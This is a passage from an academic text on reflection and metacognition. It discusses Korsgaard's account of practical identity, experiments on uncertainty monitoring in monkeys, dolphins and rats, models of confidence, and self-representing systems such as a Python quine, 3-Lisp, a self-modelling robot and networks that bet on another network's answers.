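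Korsgaard sees that this raises the regress again, since a person needs some basis for endorsing one desire and not another. She draws her answer from Kant. To act for a reason is to act on a principle, and if the will is free, nothing outside it can impose that principle. People therefore have to choose their own principles, and their choice depends on what she calls practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Someone who values herself as a psychiatrist has a reason to keep her patients' secrets. If Ben values himself as a father who means to see his child grow up, he has a reason to reject the craving, however strong it is.

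Ben may smoke anyway. Korsgaard borrows a distinction between power and authority from the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler. Reflection doesn't always have the power to determine what people do, but when they go against its verdict, they still think they ought to have followed it and punish themselves with guilt and regret. This describes the unwilling addict well. But guilt alone can't show that a verdict deserves authority, since the person brought up to avoid divorce may feel guilty about leaving a marriage even though she was right to leave.

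In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a reply to Korsgaard, Nagel (1996) asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could remain a passive observer. Korsgaard's lectures suggest an answer. She argues that a person can't be a wanton, because someone who acts on each desire as it comes must be treating the desire of the moment as a reason. That commits him to a principle, and she counts this commitment as a second-order volition. If she is right, no person could be like the addict who plans for his craving without judging it.

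Korsgaard's argument seems too quick. Some people may live by the principle that one should follow one's strongest craving. They would appeal to it to defend their behaviour, and might recommend it to others. But the addict who buys on Friday may do neither. He knows what he will want, and then the craving moves him. Saying that he is also committed to a principle doesn't help explain what he does. She could reply that he isn't acting for a reason at all. In that case, her claim is about what it takes to act for reasons, and a creature could still represent its desires without judging them.

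Practical identities can also come into question. A loyal member of a gang might wonder whether loyalty to the gang is worth anything. If he has to endorse this identity by appealing to another, he can ask the same question about that one. If he doesn't have to endorse it, it is unclear why he had to endorse his desires. Korsgaard admits that this part of her argument doesn't settle which identity a person should have. She then argues that anyone who values a particular identity must also value being human, since people need such identities only because they are reflective human beings. But a person can have a need without valuing its cause. Ben, for example, needs cigarettes because he is addicted, but he doesn't value the addiction.

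Ben may be able to reflect on his craving without a standard that nobody could question. He can test it against his wish to see his child grow up, and rely on that wish until he finds a reason to doubt it. If he later suspects that he is only repeating what his father used to say about smokers, he can examine the wish too, using whatever else he cares about.

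## Monitoring one's own uncertainty without representing it

Anna can't remember the name of the laboratory that tested the water in her well, but she feels that she knows it, so she keeps trying. If she had felt that she never knew it, she would have looked for the laboratory's letter instead. She is monitoring her own memory, since how long she tries to remember depends on how well the search is going. She could put the feeling into words and think "I know that name", but the feeling alone may be enough to keep her searching. If so, an animal with no concept of knowledge could monitor its memory too.

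### Nelson and Narens's two levels

In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published a two-level model of such processes that many researchers still use. The object level does the first-order work, such as learning a word or searching for a name, and the meta level regulates that work. Nelson and Narens use "monitoring" for the flow of information about the work up to the meta level, and "control" for the flow of instructions back down to start, continue, change or stop it.

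A student learning French vocabulary goes round this loop many times. She studies a word, judges how well she has learned it, and either goes over it again or moves on. In the exam, she may feel that she knows a word she can't yet produce, and keep trying to recall it. When an answer comes to mind, her confidence in it determines whether she writes it down. She needs monitoring as well as control, because she can decide to study a word for longer without knowing whether the extra time helped.

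Nelson and Narens also say that the meta level contains a model of the object level. This model could be very simple, perhaps a single signal that rises as the search goes badly, so it may not be a second-order representation. Psychologists usually call monitoring and control of this kind metacognition, or "cognition about cognition". Proust objects to defining metacognition as second-order, because researchers ought to find out whether it is.

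### Declining a hard question

Animals can't say they are unsure, so experimenters offer them a way to avoid answering. In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues reported on a dolphin that had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial. The dolphin answered when the tone was clearly low and skipped mostly when it was just under 2,100 hertz, where the dolphin made the most mistakes. Rhesus monkeys did much the same when they had to judge whether a box on a screen was densely or sparsely filled with dots.

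Smith's team also tested memory. Discover's *monkeys show they know what they know* describes the experiment, in which two nine-year-old rhesus monkeys saw a series of images and then a single image, and responded "there", "not there" or "don't know". Monkeys and people both tend to forget images from the middle of a list, and they responded "don't know" most often to those images.

The dolphin might simply have learned that tones just under 2,100 hertz often lead to a penalty. That explanation is harder to apply to the experiment in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001), because a monkey may remember a picture well on one trial and badly on the next. Each of the two monkeys saw a picture and waited. On two thirds of trials it could then choose to take a memory test or decline it, and on the rest it had to take the test. The test showed four pictures, and the monkey had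 to touch the one it had seen. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned an ordinary food pellet, which monkeys like less. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that the monkeys matched pictures less accurately and declined more tests after longer waits. When they could decline, they remained accurate even after long waits.

According to an explanation known as response competition, an animal that doesn't know which picture to touch may press the escape button only because nothing else attracts it. This explanation does not fit Hampton's test, because the monkeys chose whether to take the test before the four pictures appeared.

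Other experimenters have had monkeys bet on answers they have already given. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures, then nine pictures that included one of the six. The monkey touched the picture it thought it had seen before, then chose between two icons. One earned a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, and the other earned a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

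Many of these abilities carry over to new tasks. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that monkeys that had learned to decline one kind of memory test also declined others selectively. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys had to remember the order in which images appeared. They did better when more images had come between the two being tested, declined the harder tests more often, and were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. Smith's team withheld feedback until the end of each set of trials so that an animal couldn't easily connect a particular stimulus with a penalty.

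Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) conclude in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that researchers now agree great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. The evidence about capuchin monkeys is still unclear. This agreement is about monitoring, so it leaves open whether any of these animals represents its own uncertainty.

### What a cut-off can do

A very simple mechanism can produce the main pattern in Hampton's results. Suppose an animal has to tell two stimuli apart, and each trial gives it one number, x, as evidence. For one stimulus, x follows a normal distribution around +1, and for the other a normal distribution around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The animal answers by the sign of x. If it has to answer every time, its accuracy is

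P(x > 0, when the mean is +1) = Φ(1) ≈ 84%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Now let the animal decline whenever x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Out of 1,000 trials with the first stimulus, it does the following.

| Evidence | What the animal does | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Answers correctly | 691 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Declines, but would have been right | 150 |
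| Between −0.5 and 0 | Declines, and would have been wrong | 92 |
| Below −0.5 | Answers wrongly | 67 |

The animal accepts 758 trials and gets 691 of them (91 per cent) right. It would have got only 62 per cent right on the 242 trials it declines.

A longer wait weakens memory, which in this example moves the two means closer together. If they move to +0.5 and −0.5 while the cut-off stays the same, accuracy on forced trials drops to 69 per cent. The animal declines 34 per cent of trials instead of 24, and still gets 76 per cent of the accepted ones right. Like Hampton's monkeys, it does worse and declines more often after a longer wait, and does better on the tests it chooses than on forced ones.

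The mechanism uses only x, which is evidence about the stimulus. When x is close to zero, the animal is uncertain and presses the decline button, but nothing in it represents the uncertainty. As with the rule that reports altered activations, labeling the button "I don't know" would not change how the mechanism works.

### Carruthers on risk and anxiety

Carruthers thinks first-order states of this kind explain the animal results. According to Subias and colleagues, Carruthers and David Williams propose that an animal assesses how risky each option is without being aware of its own uncertainty. Carruthers also suggests that not knowing something can make an animal anxious, which may lead it to take the safe option, or curious, which may lead it to look for more information.

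In Hampton's test, suppose a pellet is worth 0.73 of a peanut to the monkey. It should then take the test only if it has at least a 73 per cent chance of success. With evidence like that in the example, the chance that an answer is right is

1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|))

which comes to 73 per cent when x is 0.5. An animal that simply maximised its rewards would therefore use exactly the cut-off in the example. It needs some expectation about whether taking the test will bring a peanut, and a faint memory can lower that expectation without the animal having any thought about its memory. People do this too. Someone who is half convinced it will rain may take a light coat without thinking about how convinced she is.

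The transfer experiments count against the idea that animals learn to avoid particular stimuli, but they are weaker evidence against Carruthers's account. If hard trials of all kinds make a monkey anxious, it can decline a new kind of hard trial for the same reason as an old one. The general problem, as Perner puts it, is to distinguish being in a state from knowing that one is in it. A monkey that is uncertain will often act differently from one that isn't, whether or not it knows that it is uncertain.

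Subias and colleagues suggest that brain studies could help. In several experiments, impairing a region at the front of monkeys' brains disturbed their judgements about what they remembered or perceived, but not the memory or perception itself. Monkeys are also subject to metacognitive illusions, in which misleading cues, such as how alike the pictures are, make them bet too much or too little on their answers. These findings suggest that a monkey's choice to decline or bet doesn't depend only on the strength of its memory. Carruthers's account allows for this. The monkey could be assessing its risk of losing a peanut rather than its own memory, even if that assessment has its own brain circuits and is subject to its own illusions.

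Some studies of apes look more like reflection. In one, chimpanzees chose between two boxes containing rewards of different sizes. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show the rewards through lenses that magnified or shrank them. When this second view conflicted with their first choice, the chimpanzees looked into the boxes from above before choosing again. Five-year-old children did this too, but three-year-olds did not. The chimpanzees may have been questioning their earlier belief, or they may just have wanted more evidence about which reward was larger because the evidence they had conflicted, much as Peacocke's thinker reconsiders the empty driveway without thinking about her beliefs.

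### Proust's two kinds of self-evaluation

Proust agrees that a monkey can decline a test without representing its own mental states, but thinks that it is still evaluating itself. In her view, people and some other animals guide their thinking with what she calls noetic feelings, such as feeling sure or feeling that a name is about to come. *Metacognition and metarepresentation* (Proust, 2007) argues that using these feelings differs in kind from having thoughts about one's thoughts, because each has properties that the other lacks.

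| Property | Rough meaning | Where Proust finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contiguity | The evaluation arises from the very activity it evaluates | Monitoring |
| Epistemic transparency | A thinker can tell how she is doing without having to interpret herself | Monitoring |
| Procedural reflexivity | The process is about itself because of how it works, without any thought of "me" | Monitoring |
| Open-ended recursion | Thoughts can be about thoughts about thoughts, and so on | Second-order representation |
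| Free use in inference | The thought can combine with anything else the thinker believes | Second-order representation |

Causal contiguity separates Anna's feeling about the laboratory's name from most thoughts about minds. Her feeling depends on the search she is making now, whereas she can think about what her neighbour believed last year or what a character in a novel believes. But some second-order thoughts are also causally contiguous. When she notices that she believes it is raining, the belief itself may cause her to notice. Monitoring therefore requires causal contiguity, while second-order representation only allows it.

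Illusions are a problem for Proust's claim that monitoring is epistemically transparent. People can feel that they know an answer because the question is familiar, and monkeys can bet too much because of a misleading cue. If transparency means that feelings of knowing are always accurate, monitoring isn't transparent. The claim is more plausible if transparency means only that the feeling seems immediate, but on Carruthers's account of self-interpretation, second-order thoughts seem immediate too.

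Procedural reflexivity is a better candidate. Kornell's monkeys bet on the answers they had just given. They needed no concept of themselves to do this, because the apparatus only offered bets on their own answers. This supports Proust's claim that monitoring can work without thoughts about oneself, although many simple control systems also regulate only themselves.

Recursion is a less useful test. Anna can wonder whether Ben suspects that she doubts his promise to quit, and nothing suggests that a monkey can do anything similar. But a creature might be able to represent its own beliefs without going a level further, so a lack of recursion would show only that its second-order thoughts were limited.

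The last property matters most for reflection. If Anna thinks "I don't know the name of that laboratory", she can conclude that she can't report it to the authorities, that she should have filed the letter, or that her memory is getting worse. A feeling of uncertainty might only make her hesitate. But the difference seems to be one of degree. The monkeys in the transfer experiments used their uncertainty in several tasks and to choose between several responses. That is more than a single fixed reaction, but much less than Anna can do with her thought. Proust's list shows that monitoring can occur without the kind of second-order thought that people put into words, but it is weaker evidence that there are no intermediate cases.

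### Langland-Hassan's reply

In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, a commentary on Proust's 2013 book, Langland-Hassan draws on an objection from Perner to ask why the monkeys' ability should count as self-evaluation. A monkey that declines a test may have judged only that the test is difficult. That judgement depends on the monkey's abilities, but a person's judgement that a room is hot also depends on the person, and nobody thinks it is about her mind.

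Proust replies to a similar worry with a model that has two mechanisms. One gathers evidence for each possible answer and picks the answer whose evidence first reaches a threshold. The other adjusts the threshold based on past successes and failures. The second mechanism looks like a monitor of the first, but Langland-Hassan points out that we could equally describe it as working out how difficult a question can be before answering stops being worthwhile, in which case it tracks only the task.

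Langland-Hassan also objects to Proust's account of what the feelings represent. She holds that they represent features of a thought's physical carrier, not the thought's content, so they aren't second-order representations. But her model describes a computation, which could run on very different brains or machines. The second mechanism would respond to the same values in all of them, so it seems wrong to say it represents something about neurons. Proust could say instead that it represents the first mechanism's content without using concepts. But he warns that this would make metacognition too common. The brain constantly compares predicted movements with actual ones, so even swatting a fly would count as metacognition.

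Langland-Hassan connects the monkeys to Byrne's rule for self-knowledge, on which a person moves from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining". The rule doesn't explain how people know that they have no opinion, because no fact about the weather in San Francisco would lead someone to conclude that she has no idea whether it is raining there. Langland-Hassan suggests a further rule, that if a question is very difficult, a person should believe that she doesn't know the answer. A monkey that can tell hard questions from easy ones can carry out the first half of this procedure, and a person who also has the concept of knowledge can complete it.

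This makes the animal studies relevant to reflection without implying that the animals reflect. It also fits the illusions, since someone who finds a question misleadingly easy would wrongly conclude that she knows the answer. However, the difficulty has to be relative to her. Langland-Hassan accepts this and says that the person assesses it by trying to answer, not by an objective standard. So the monkey's judgement would be about the question, but the monkey could reach it only by trying to answer.

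### Rats that wait for water

Brain activity might show whether an animal represents its own uncertainty, even if behaviour can't. In 2008 Adam Kepecs, Naoshige Uchida, Hatim Zariwala and Zachary Mainen reported recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, in rats that were judging smells. Each rat sniffed a mixture of two odours and went to a port on the left or right, depending on which odour was stronger. The closer the mixture was to equal parts, the harder it was to judge, so 56 parts to 44 was harder than 68 to 32. The rat then had to wait to find out whether it would get water, and during the wait the firing of some neurons predicted whether its choice was wrong. In a related test, rats that could abandon the wait and start a new trial did so more often when they were likely to have made a mistake.

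The neurons' activity indicated more confidence for easier mixtures when the rats chose correctly, but less confidence for easier mixtures when they chose wrongly. On a graph, the two trends look like part of an X. The earlier example produces the same pattern if we treat the distance of x from zero as the animal's confidence and vary how far the two means are from zero. The pattern therefore doesn't require the rats to have noticed their mistakes, though it may suggest that they did, since an error on an easy mixture is more obvious.

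| Distance of each mean from zero | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard) | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 (easy) | 2.06 | 0.37 |

The animal makes a mistake on an easy trial only when x falls below zero despite its mean of 2, and x rarely falls far below. The animal is then less confident only because x is near zero, not because it has detected a mistake. Fleming and Daw (2017) make this point with simulations in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* and warn that the pattern in the rats' neurons doesn't by itself require anything more complex.

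### Fleming and Daw's second-order model

With this cut-off, the animal can never think that it is probably wrong, because the same number determines both its answer and its confidence. If x is 0.1, it gives the positive answer with 55 per cent confidence, and if x is −0.1, it gives the negative answer with the same confidence. Its confidence can't fall below 50 per cent. Yet people who press the wrong key in a quick task often realise it at once, without being told. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a signal called the error-related negativity around the moment of the mistake.

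More evidence after the decision would be enough to explain this. Suppose x is 0.3 and the animal answers "right", but then gets a second, independent piece of evidence of −1.1. Together they favour "left", and the chance that its answer was correct falls to 17 per cent. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, argue that both confidence and error detection depend on processing evidence after a decision. Fleming and Daw call this the post-decisional model. It can detect errors, but it still concerns only the stimulus.

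Their second-order model starts with two people. One watches dots move and says whether they are moving left or right. The other sees the same dots, hears the first person's answer, and has to judge whether it is correct. She can use what she saw herself, but the answer is also evidence, because the other person saw something that led him to give it. How much weight she should give his answer depends on how noisy his view and hers are, and on how far their errors tend to coincide. Fleming and Daw propose that people assess their own decisions in the same way. One internal signal produces the answer, and a partly separate signal serves for judging confidence:

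confidence = P(the answer is correct | confidence signal, answer, noise in both signals, correlation between them)

Suppose both signals have a mean of +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, a standard deviation of 1, and a noise correlation of 0.6. The model then gives these results.

| Confidence signal | Chance that the motion is rightward, ignoring the answer | Confidence after answering "right" | Confidence after answering "left" |
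|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 88% | 92% | 34% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| −1 | 12% | 34% | 92% |

The 34 per cent in the bottom row comes from Bayes' rule. Given a confidence signal of −1, the person would answer "right" 40.1 per cent of the time if the motion were rightward and 10.6 per cent of the time if it were leftward, so

(0.119 × 0.401) / (0.119 × 0.401 + 0.881 × 0.106) ≈ 0.34

The person has answered "right" and now thinks she was probably wrong. But her confidence doesn't drop to 12 per cent, because her answer is evidence that her other signal favoured "right". This is clearer in the middle row, where her confidence signal gives no information about the motion, yet she is 69 per cent confident because her decisions are usually correct.

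If the two signals were identical, the model would reduce to the simple one and could never detect an error. A more independent confidence signal lets the model detect more errors and can raise its metacognitive efficiency above the simple model's maximum.

If people learn from their own answers, making a decision should change their confidence. Fleming and Daw therefore also predict that people who answer before rating their confidence will be better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones than people who rate it first, and slightly less confident overall. The post-decisional model can't easily match this prediction. In a 2016 experiment by Marta Siedlecka and colleagues, people judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when they rated it after answering, but the difference in overall confidence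 wasn't statistically significant. In another study, Fleming and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate a brain area involved in planning movements. When the pulse favoured a different movement from the one people made, they became less confident in correct answers, although they performed as well as before.

These results support the idea that people use their own actions as evidence, which fits Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others. They don't yet show that people have second-order representations. Fleming and Daw describe what a well-designed system would compute, but leave open how the brain computes it. Through practice, a brain could learn to link signals and answers to levels of confidence, as in the table above, without any state that represents the signal behind the decision. Differences between confidence and accuracy can't settle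 the question either. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (Khalvati, Kiani and Rao, 2021) uses a single model of how monkeys infer the direction of motion to account for their choices and their bets on those choices. The model also reproduces several well-known mismatches between confidence and accuracy.

A more revealing test would change what someone believes about her own reliability and leave everything else the same. Fleming says in a later review that people's confidence depends on their models of their own cognitive system as well as of the world. The pilot Aisha has such a model, so she should lose confidence in her fuel calculation when she realises how high she is, even though her evidence about the fuel hasn't changed. If she relied instead on a table she had learned through practice on the ground, her confidence would stay the same. This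 test is harder to run on a monkey, because an experimenter can't tell it that its memory is unreliable. He would have to retrain it, and the retraining might only teach it a new table.

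## How a system can contain a description of itself

Aisha loses confidence in her sums because she has some idea of how her own mind works. That idea is part of her mind, so a complete version would have to include itself. In 1899 the philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated the problem with an exact map of England drawn on the ground in England. Because the map is part of the country, it has to show itself, and the map within it has to show a smaller one, without end. This suggests that no finite system could represent itself completely.

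The objection doesn't apply to everyday reflection, since Anna represents only one of her beliefs at a time. It also fails for complete descriptions of some things, because a description can include a rule for producing a part instead of the part itself.

### A program that prints itself

Suppose a programmer wants a program that prints its own text without looking it up in a file. She might start with the instruction "print" and put the program's text after it in quotation marks. But the program now contains a quotation, so the quoted text has to contain that quotation too, and she is in the same position as Royce's mapmaker. The following line, in the programming language Python, avoids the problem:

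```
t = 't = {!r}; print(t.format(t))'; print(t.format(t))
```

It works like this:

1. The computer stores everything between the two quotation marks under the name t.
2. The stored text is nearly the whole program, but it has a gap, marked {!r}, where the quotation should be.
3. The last instruction, outside the quotation marks, tells the computer to fill the gap with the stored text itself, in quotation marks, and print the result.
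4. The result is the original line, character for character.

The program uses the stored text twice, first as a pattern with a gap and then as the text that fills the gap. The stored text doesn't have to contain its own quotation, because the last instruction inserts that quotation into the gap.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, now called the recursion theorem. In plain words, whatever a computer can do with the text of a program, some program does with its own text. In symbols, for every computable procedure f there is a program e such that

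φₑ(y) = f(e, y)

where φₑ(y) is what program e produces from the input y. If f prints the text it receives, e is a self-printing program. If f counts the letters, e is a program that reports its own length. Programmers can therefore write "get my own text" as a step in any program, and there will be some way to carry it out.

A program that has a complete description of itself may still be unable to work out everything that follows from that description, including what it will do. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program it might receive, whether that program will ever stop.

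### Breuer's limit on self-measurement

The text of a self-printing program doesn't change as the program runs, so it doesn't show how far the computer has got. Similarly, someone with a perfect account of how human brains form beliefs wouldn't learn from it that she believes her well water is safe. To reflect, a person needs to know something about her current state, which changes as she investigates it.

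In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes by fixed laws or partly by chance.

A small machine shows why we should expect such a limit. Suppose it has ten on-off switches, which can be set in 1,024 ways, and three of them serve as a gauge. The gauge has eight possible readings, so each reading covers 128 states of the machine. Using more of the switches for the gauge doesn't remove the problem. As long as one switch remains outside the gauge, two states that differ only in that switch will give the same reading.

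This rules out a part of the machine that could tell every possible present state of the whole from every other. It leaves a good deal possible:

- The gauge can report particular facts, such as whether the seventh switch is on.
- If the machine only ever enters eight of its 1,024 states, and the gauge reads differently in each, then the gauge distinguishes all the states that actually occur.
- The machine can store its own program, because the program stays the same while the machine runs.
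- An outside observer can record all ten switches.

Breuer's wording also concerns *present* states, so it doesn't by itself rule out an accurate record of an earlier state. This machine, however, has no room to keep a full record.

An observer at the limit may form a false picture as well as an incomplete one. The physicist Eugene Wigner imagined measuring a friend who is measuring something else. *The Measurement Problem Is the “Measurement” Problem* (2018) explains that in Breuer's case the observer tries to measure his own state, "as if Wigner had been his own friend". *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (Breuer, 1996) applies the limit to a measuring device together with the object it measures. Quantum theory may describe the pair as a combination of several outcomes, which appears mathematically as interference between them. The device can't determine whether that interference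 is present, and it may systematically misidentify a state with interference as one without it.

None of this prevents Anna from reflecting on her belief about her well. She needs to distinguish believing that the water is safe from not believing it, and she can do that without distinguishing every possible state of her brain.

### 3-Lisp

A system's description of its present state is of little use unless it affects what the system does. If a programmer altered the self-printing program's stored text halfway through a run, the computer would print something different but carry on running the original program. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith designed a programming language, 3-Lisp, in which a running program can obtain a description of its own state and change what it is doing by changing how it uses that description.

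In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, Smith (1984) sets three requirements for a system that reasons about itself. It needs an account of itself, a connection between the account and the system, and a vantage point far enough away to see itself but close enough to see the details. Without that connection, the system would be like a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without realising that he is talking about himself.

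The connection between a system and its description of itself has to run both ways. Smith compares this to a magic kingdom in which a cake automatically yields its recipe and a recipe automatically yields its cake. He also imagines someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs to know what she was doing when the canoe went over, and a general description of herself wouldn't include that. Working out a better technique helps only if she paddles differently afterwards. The second direction is missing when Anna stops trusting her well but still pours the baby a glass of water out of habit.

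An ordinary Lisp program can come close to describing itself without meeting this requirement. Lisp stores programs in the same form as other data, so a programmer can write a Lisp program that runs other Lisp programs. This program is the inner processor, and whatever runs it is the outer processor. A program gives the same results on either one. But if the outer processor has given the name x a value, a program on the inner one can't look that value up. If a program on the inner processor stops early, the inner processor keeps going. The inner processor is an accurate model of how Lisp works, but it isn't connected to the particular computation running it.

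In 3-Lisp, a processor written in 3-Lisp runs each program, another such processor runs that one, and so on in an infinite tower. A program can call a special function, a reflective procedure, which runs one level up, as part of the processor running the program. The procedure receives the material the program passed to it, the *environment* (a record of which names currently stand for which values) and the *continuation* (what the processor was going to do with the result). *3-lisp*, an online guide to the language, says that programmers now usually call this reification, because it turns the state of a computation into something a program can handle.

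Smith gives several short examples.

| Procedure | What it does with the description | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| three | Passes the number 3 to the continuation | 11 + three gives 14 |
| bound | Looks for a name in the environment | Reports whether the name has a value |
| quit | Throws the continuation away | The computation stops |
| catch | Keeps one continuation so that a later step can use it instead of its own | The steps in between never happen |

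Smith illustrates the last one with a program that computes 2 + (3 × (4 ÷ *something*)), where *something* is a call to a procedure named punt with the number 15. If punt simply returned 15, the answer would be 2.8. But the programmer has used catch to save the continuation from just before the multiplication. When the computer reaches punt, it abandons the division and the multiplication, takes 15 back to that earlier point, and adds 2 to get 17. The program has changed what it does next by using the continuation, a description of what it was about to do.

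The tower looks like Royce's map, but Smith argues that a computer can run it because only a finite number of levels at the bottom contain information specific to the program. The levels above them all work in the same standard way. He reports that about 50 lines of code in a simpler language, 2-Lisp, can do the work of the whole tower. As in the self-printing program, a finite rule replaces an endless series of copies.

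The description includes the environment and the continuation but not the activity that drives the computation. While a reflective procedure examines the program below it, only a procedure on the next level up could examine the reflective procedure's own environment and continuation. So no part of 3-Lisp has to describe the present state of the whole system, including itself.

Singh and colleagues use reflective programs to explain second-order computation. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. By that definition, 3-Lisp has second-order representations. But unlike Anna, who can be wrong about what she believes, a 3-Lisp program can't be wrong about what it was going to do next at the moment the processor hands over its continuation, because the processor carries on from that same continuation.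 3-Lisp also differs from Anna in having no standard for judging the state it describes. Its quit procedure stops a computation because a programmer decided that it should.

### A robot that models its own body

3-Lisp gets an accurate description because its processor needs the same information to run the program. A system without that information has to work out a description of itself from evidence. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated this in 2006 with a four-legged robot that started with no description of how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured its body's tilt.

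The robot first made a random movement and recorded the tilt. Its program then searched for body plans that would explain the result, and kept 15 candidates. Next, it looked for a movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, since the result would best show which candidates were wrong. The robot made that movement, and the program revised the candidates. After 16 rounds, the program took the best candidate, used it to work out in simulation how to move forward, and tried the result on the real body. The real robot moved less predictably than the simulated one, but it showed a clear forward trend, which random movements didn't produce.

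The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program repeated the cycle, found that the leg was shorter, and produced a different way of moving. When the robot instead chose its test movements at random, with a similar amount of computing and the same number of movements, it was less likely to find the right body plan.

This is a self-model with a causal connection in both directions. A change in the body changes the model, and a change in the model changes how the robot moves. The model can also be wrong, as it was just after the leg broke. But it isn't a second-order representation, because it represents legs and joints, which are not representations. Like Anna's belief that her feet are wet, the model is about its owner but not about anything in its owner's mind.

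The robot comes closer to representing its own representations when it chooses its tests, because its program measures how much its candidate models disagree. Across 30 runs, disagreement was moderately correlated with how wrong the models were, so in principle the robot could have used it as a warning that its models of its body were still inaccurate. But the robot used disagreement only to pick its next movement. The researchers treated agreement as a sign of success when they chose which run's model to use. The robot could therefore monitor its models without needing any state that represented them as mistaken.

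### Networks that bet on another network's answers

In *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (2007), Axel Cleeremans, Bert Timmermans and Antoine Pasquali tried to build a system that does represent its own representations. They started from a network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on the family trees of an English and an Italian family. It learned to complete statements such as "Maria is the wife of Roberto", and some of its internal units came to distinguish English people from Italian ones, although nothing in the input marked nationality. Yet the network could use this information only to complete statements. The paper describes the knowledge, using a distinction from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, as being in the system but not *for* the system.

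They proposed to make it available by adding a second network that observes the first. In one simulation, the second network learned to reproduce the state of the whole first network from that network's five hidden units. For part of the training, it did this better than the first network recognised digits. But reproducing a state doesn't mean representing it as a representation. Similarly, an artist who copies a photograph makes another picture of the same scene, not a picture of a photograph.

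In another simulation, the second network bet on whether the first network's answers were right. The first network had seven input units, one for each bar of a digit on a digital watch, 100 hidden units, and ten output units, one for each digit. Its hidden units also fed the second network, which had 100 hidden units and two output units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. During training, the second network learned to bet high when the first was right and low when it was wrong.

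The second network, which bet on whether the first network's answers were right, soon did well, then got worse until about the fortieth round of training, and then improved. Around the fortieth round, the first network was right about half the time and the second bet no better than chance. Cleeremans and colleagues found that the second network had mostly bet low while the first was usually wrong, and later switched to betting high. This makes its good results much less impressive, because always betting low is correct 90 per cent of the time when the first network gets only one answer in ten right. No fixed strategy works when the first network is right half the time, so the chance-level bets at that point are the best evidence that the second network couldn't yet tell right answers from wrong ones.

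### Units that compare

In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) described a later version in which the second network gets better information. The first network's task is to reproduce its input. A row of comparator units subtracts each output from the corresponding input, so if an output should be 1 but is 0.9, the difference is 0.1. The second network receives only these differences and learns to weigh them when it bets. The researchers fixed the subtraction in advance, so the network didn't have to learn it.

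They used this design to simulate an experiment by Persaud, McLeod and Cowey with a patient known as GY. GY has blindsight, which means he can often say where something is in the blind part of his visual field, although he reports not seeing it. In the experiment, he bet on his answers for both faint and clear stimuli. The researchers trained 15 networks, then tested them on patterns with and without added noise. A good bet is a high one on a right answer or a low one on a wrong answer. The last two rows below are calculated from the published percentages.

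| | GY, faint | Networks, noisy | GY, clear | Networks, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 74% | 78.5% | 90% | 80% |
| Good bets | 32% | 48.5% | 80% | 66% |
| Answers right after a high bet | 67% | 94% | 97% | 92% |
| Answers right after a low bet | 76% | 72% | 69% | 66% |

Pasquali and colleagues regard this as a close match, because the networks answered well in both conditions but bet well only in the second. But the lower rows show a mismatch. When the stimuli were faint, GY's high bets were no more accurate than his low ones, so his bets showed no sign that he could tell when he was right. With noisy patterns, the networks' high bets were almost always on right answers. They made few good bets overall because they bet low so often, not because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong. Always betting high would have given them more good bets in both conditions.

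A second simulation tested whether the skill carries over to new material. Before the main task, the networks practised on random patterns. The first network learned only half of these, and the second learned to bet high when the first network's output matched its input. The researchers then erased what the first network had learned, left the second as it was, and trained the first on strings of letters that followed hidden rules. After short training, the first network was right 72 per cent of the time and the second made good bets 56 per cent of the time. After long training, these figures rose to 98 and 65 per cent.

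Betting improved mostly because the first network was right more often. If the second network had placed the same number of high bets at random, it would have made 48 per cent good bets after short training and 63 per cent after long training. It beat random betting by about eight points after short training and two after long training, when only 2 per cent of the first network's answers were wrong and there were few errors to detect. The result after short training suggests that the second network had learned something that applied to strings it had never encountered, and wasn't just remembering which inputs the first network got wrong.

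### Whether the second network is only another classifier

One could describe everything the second network does without mentioning representations of representations. Like the first network, it sorts a list of numbers into one of two classes. As with the sentiment readout, relabeling its outputs, for example as "familiar" and "unfamiliar", would not change how it works.

Pasquali and colleagues reply that their second network receives the first network's error, whereas the cut-off for declining hard trials simply reuses the signal behind the answer. They therefore conclude that the second network has learned to judge accuracy independently of the task. Receiving the error does set it apart from a sentiment readout, because the error is the difference between what the first network received and what it reproduced, which reflects how well the first network represents something.

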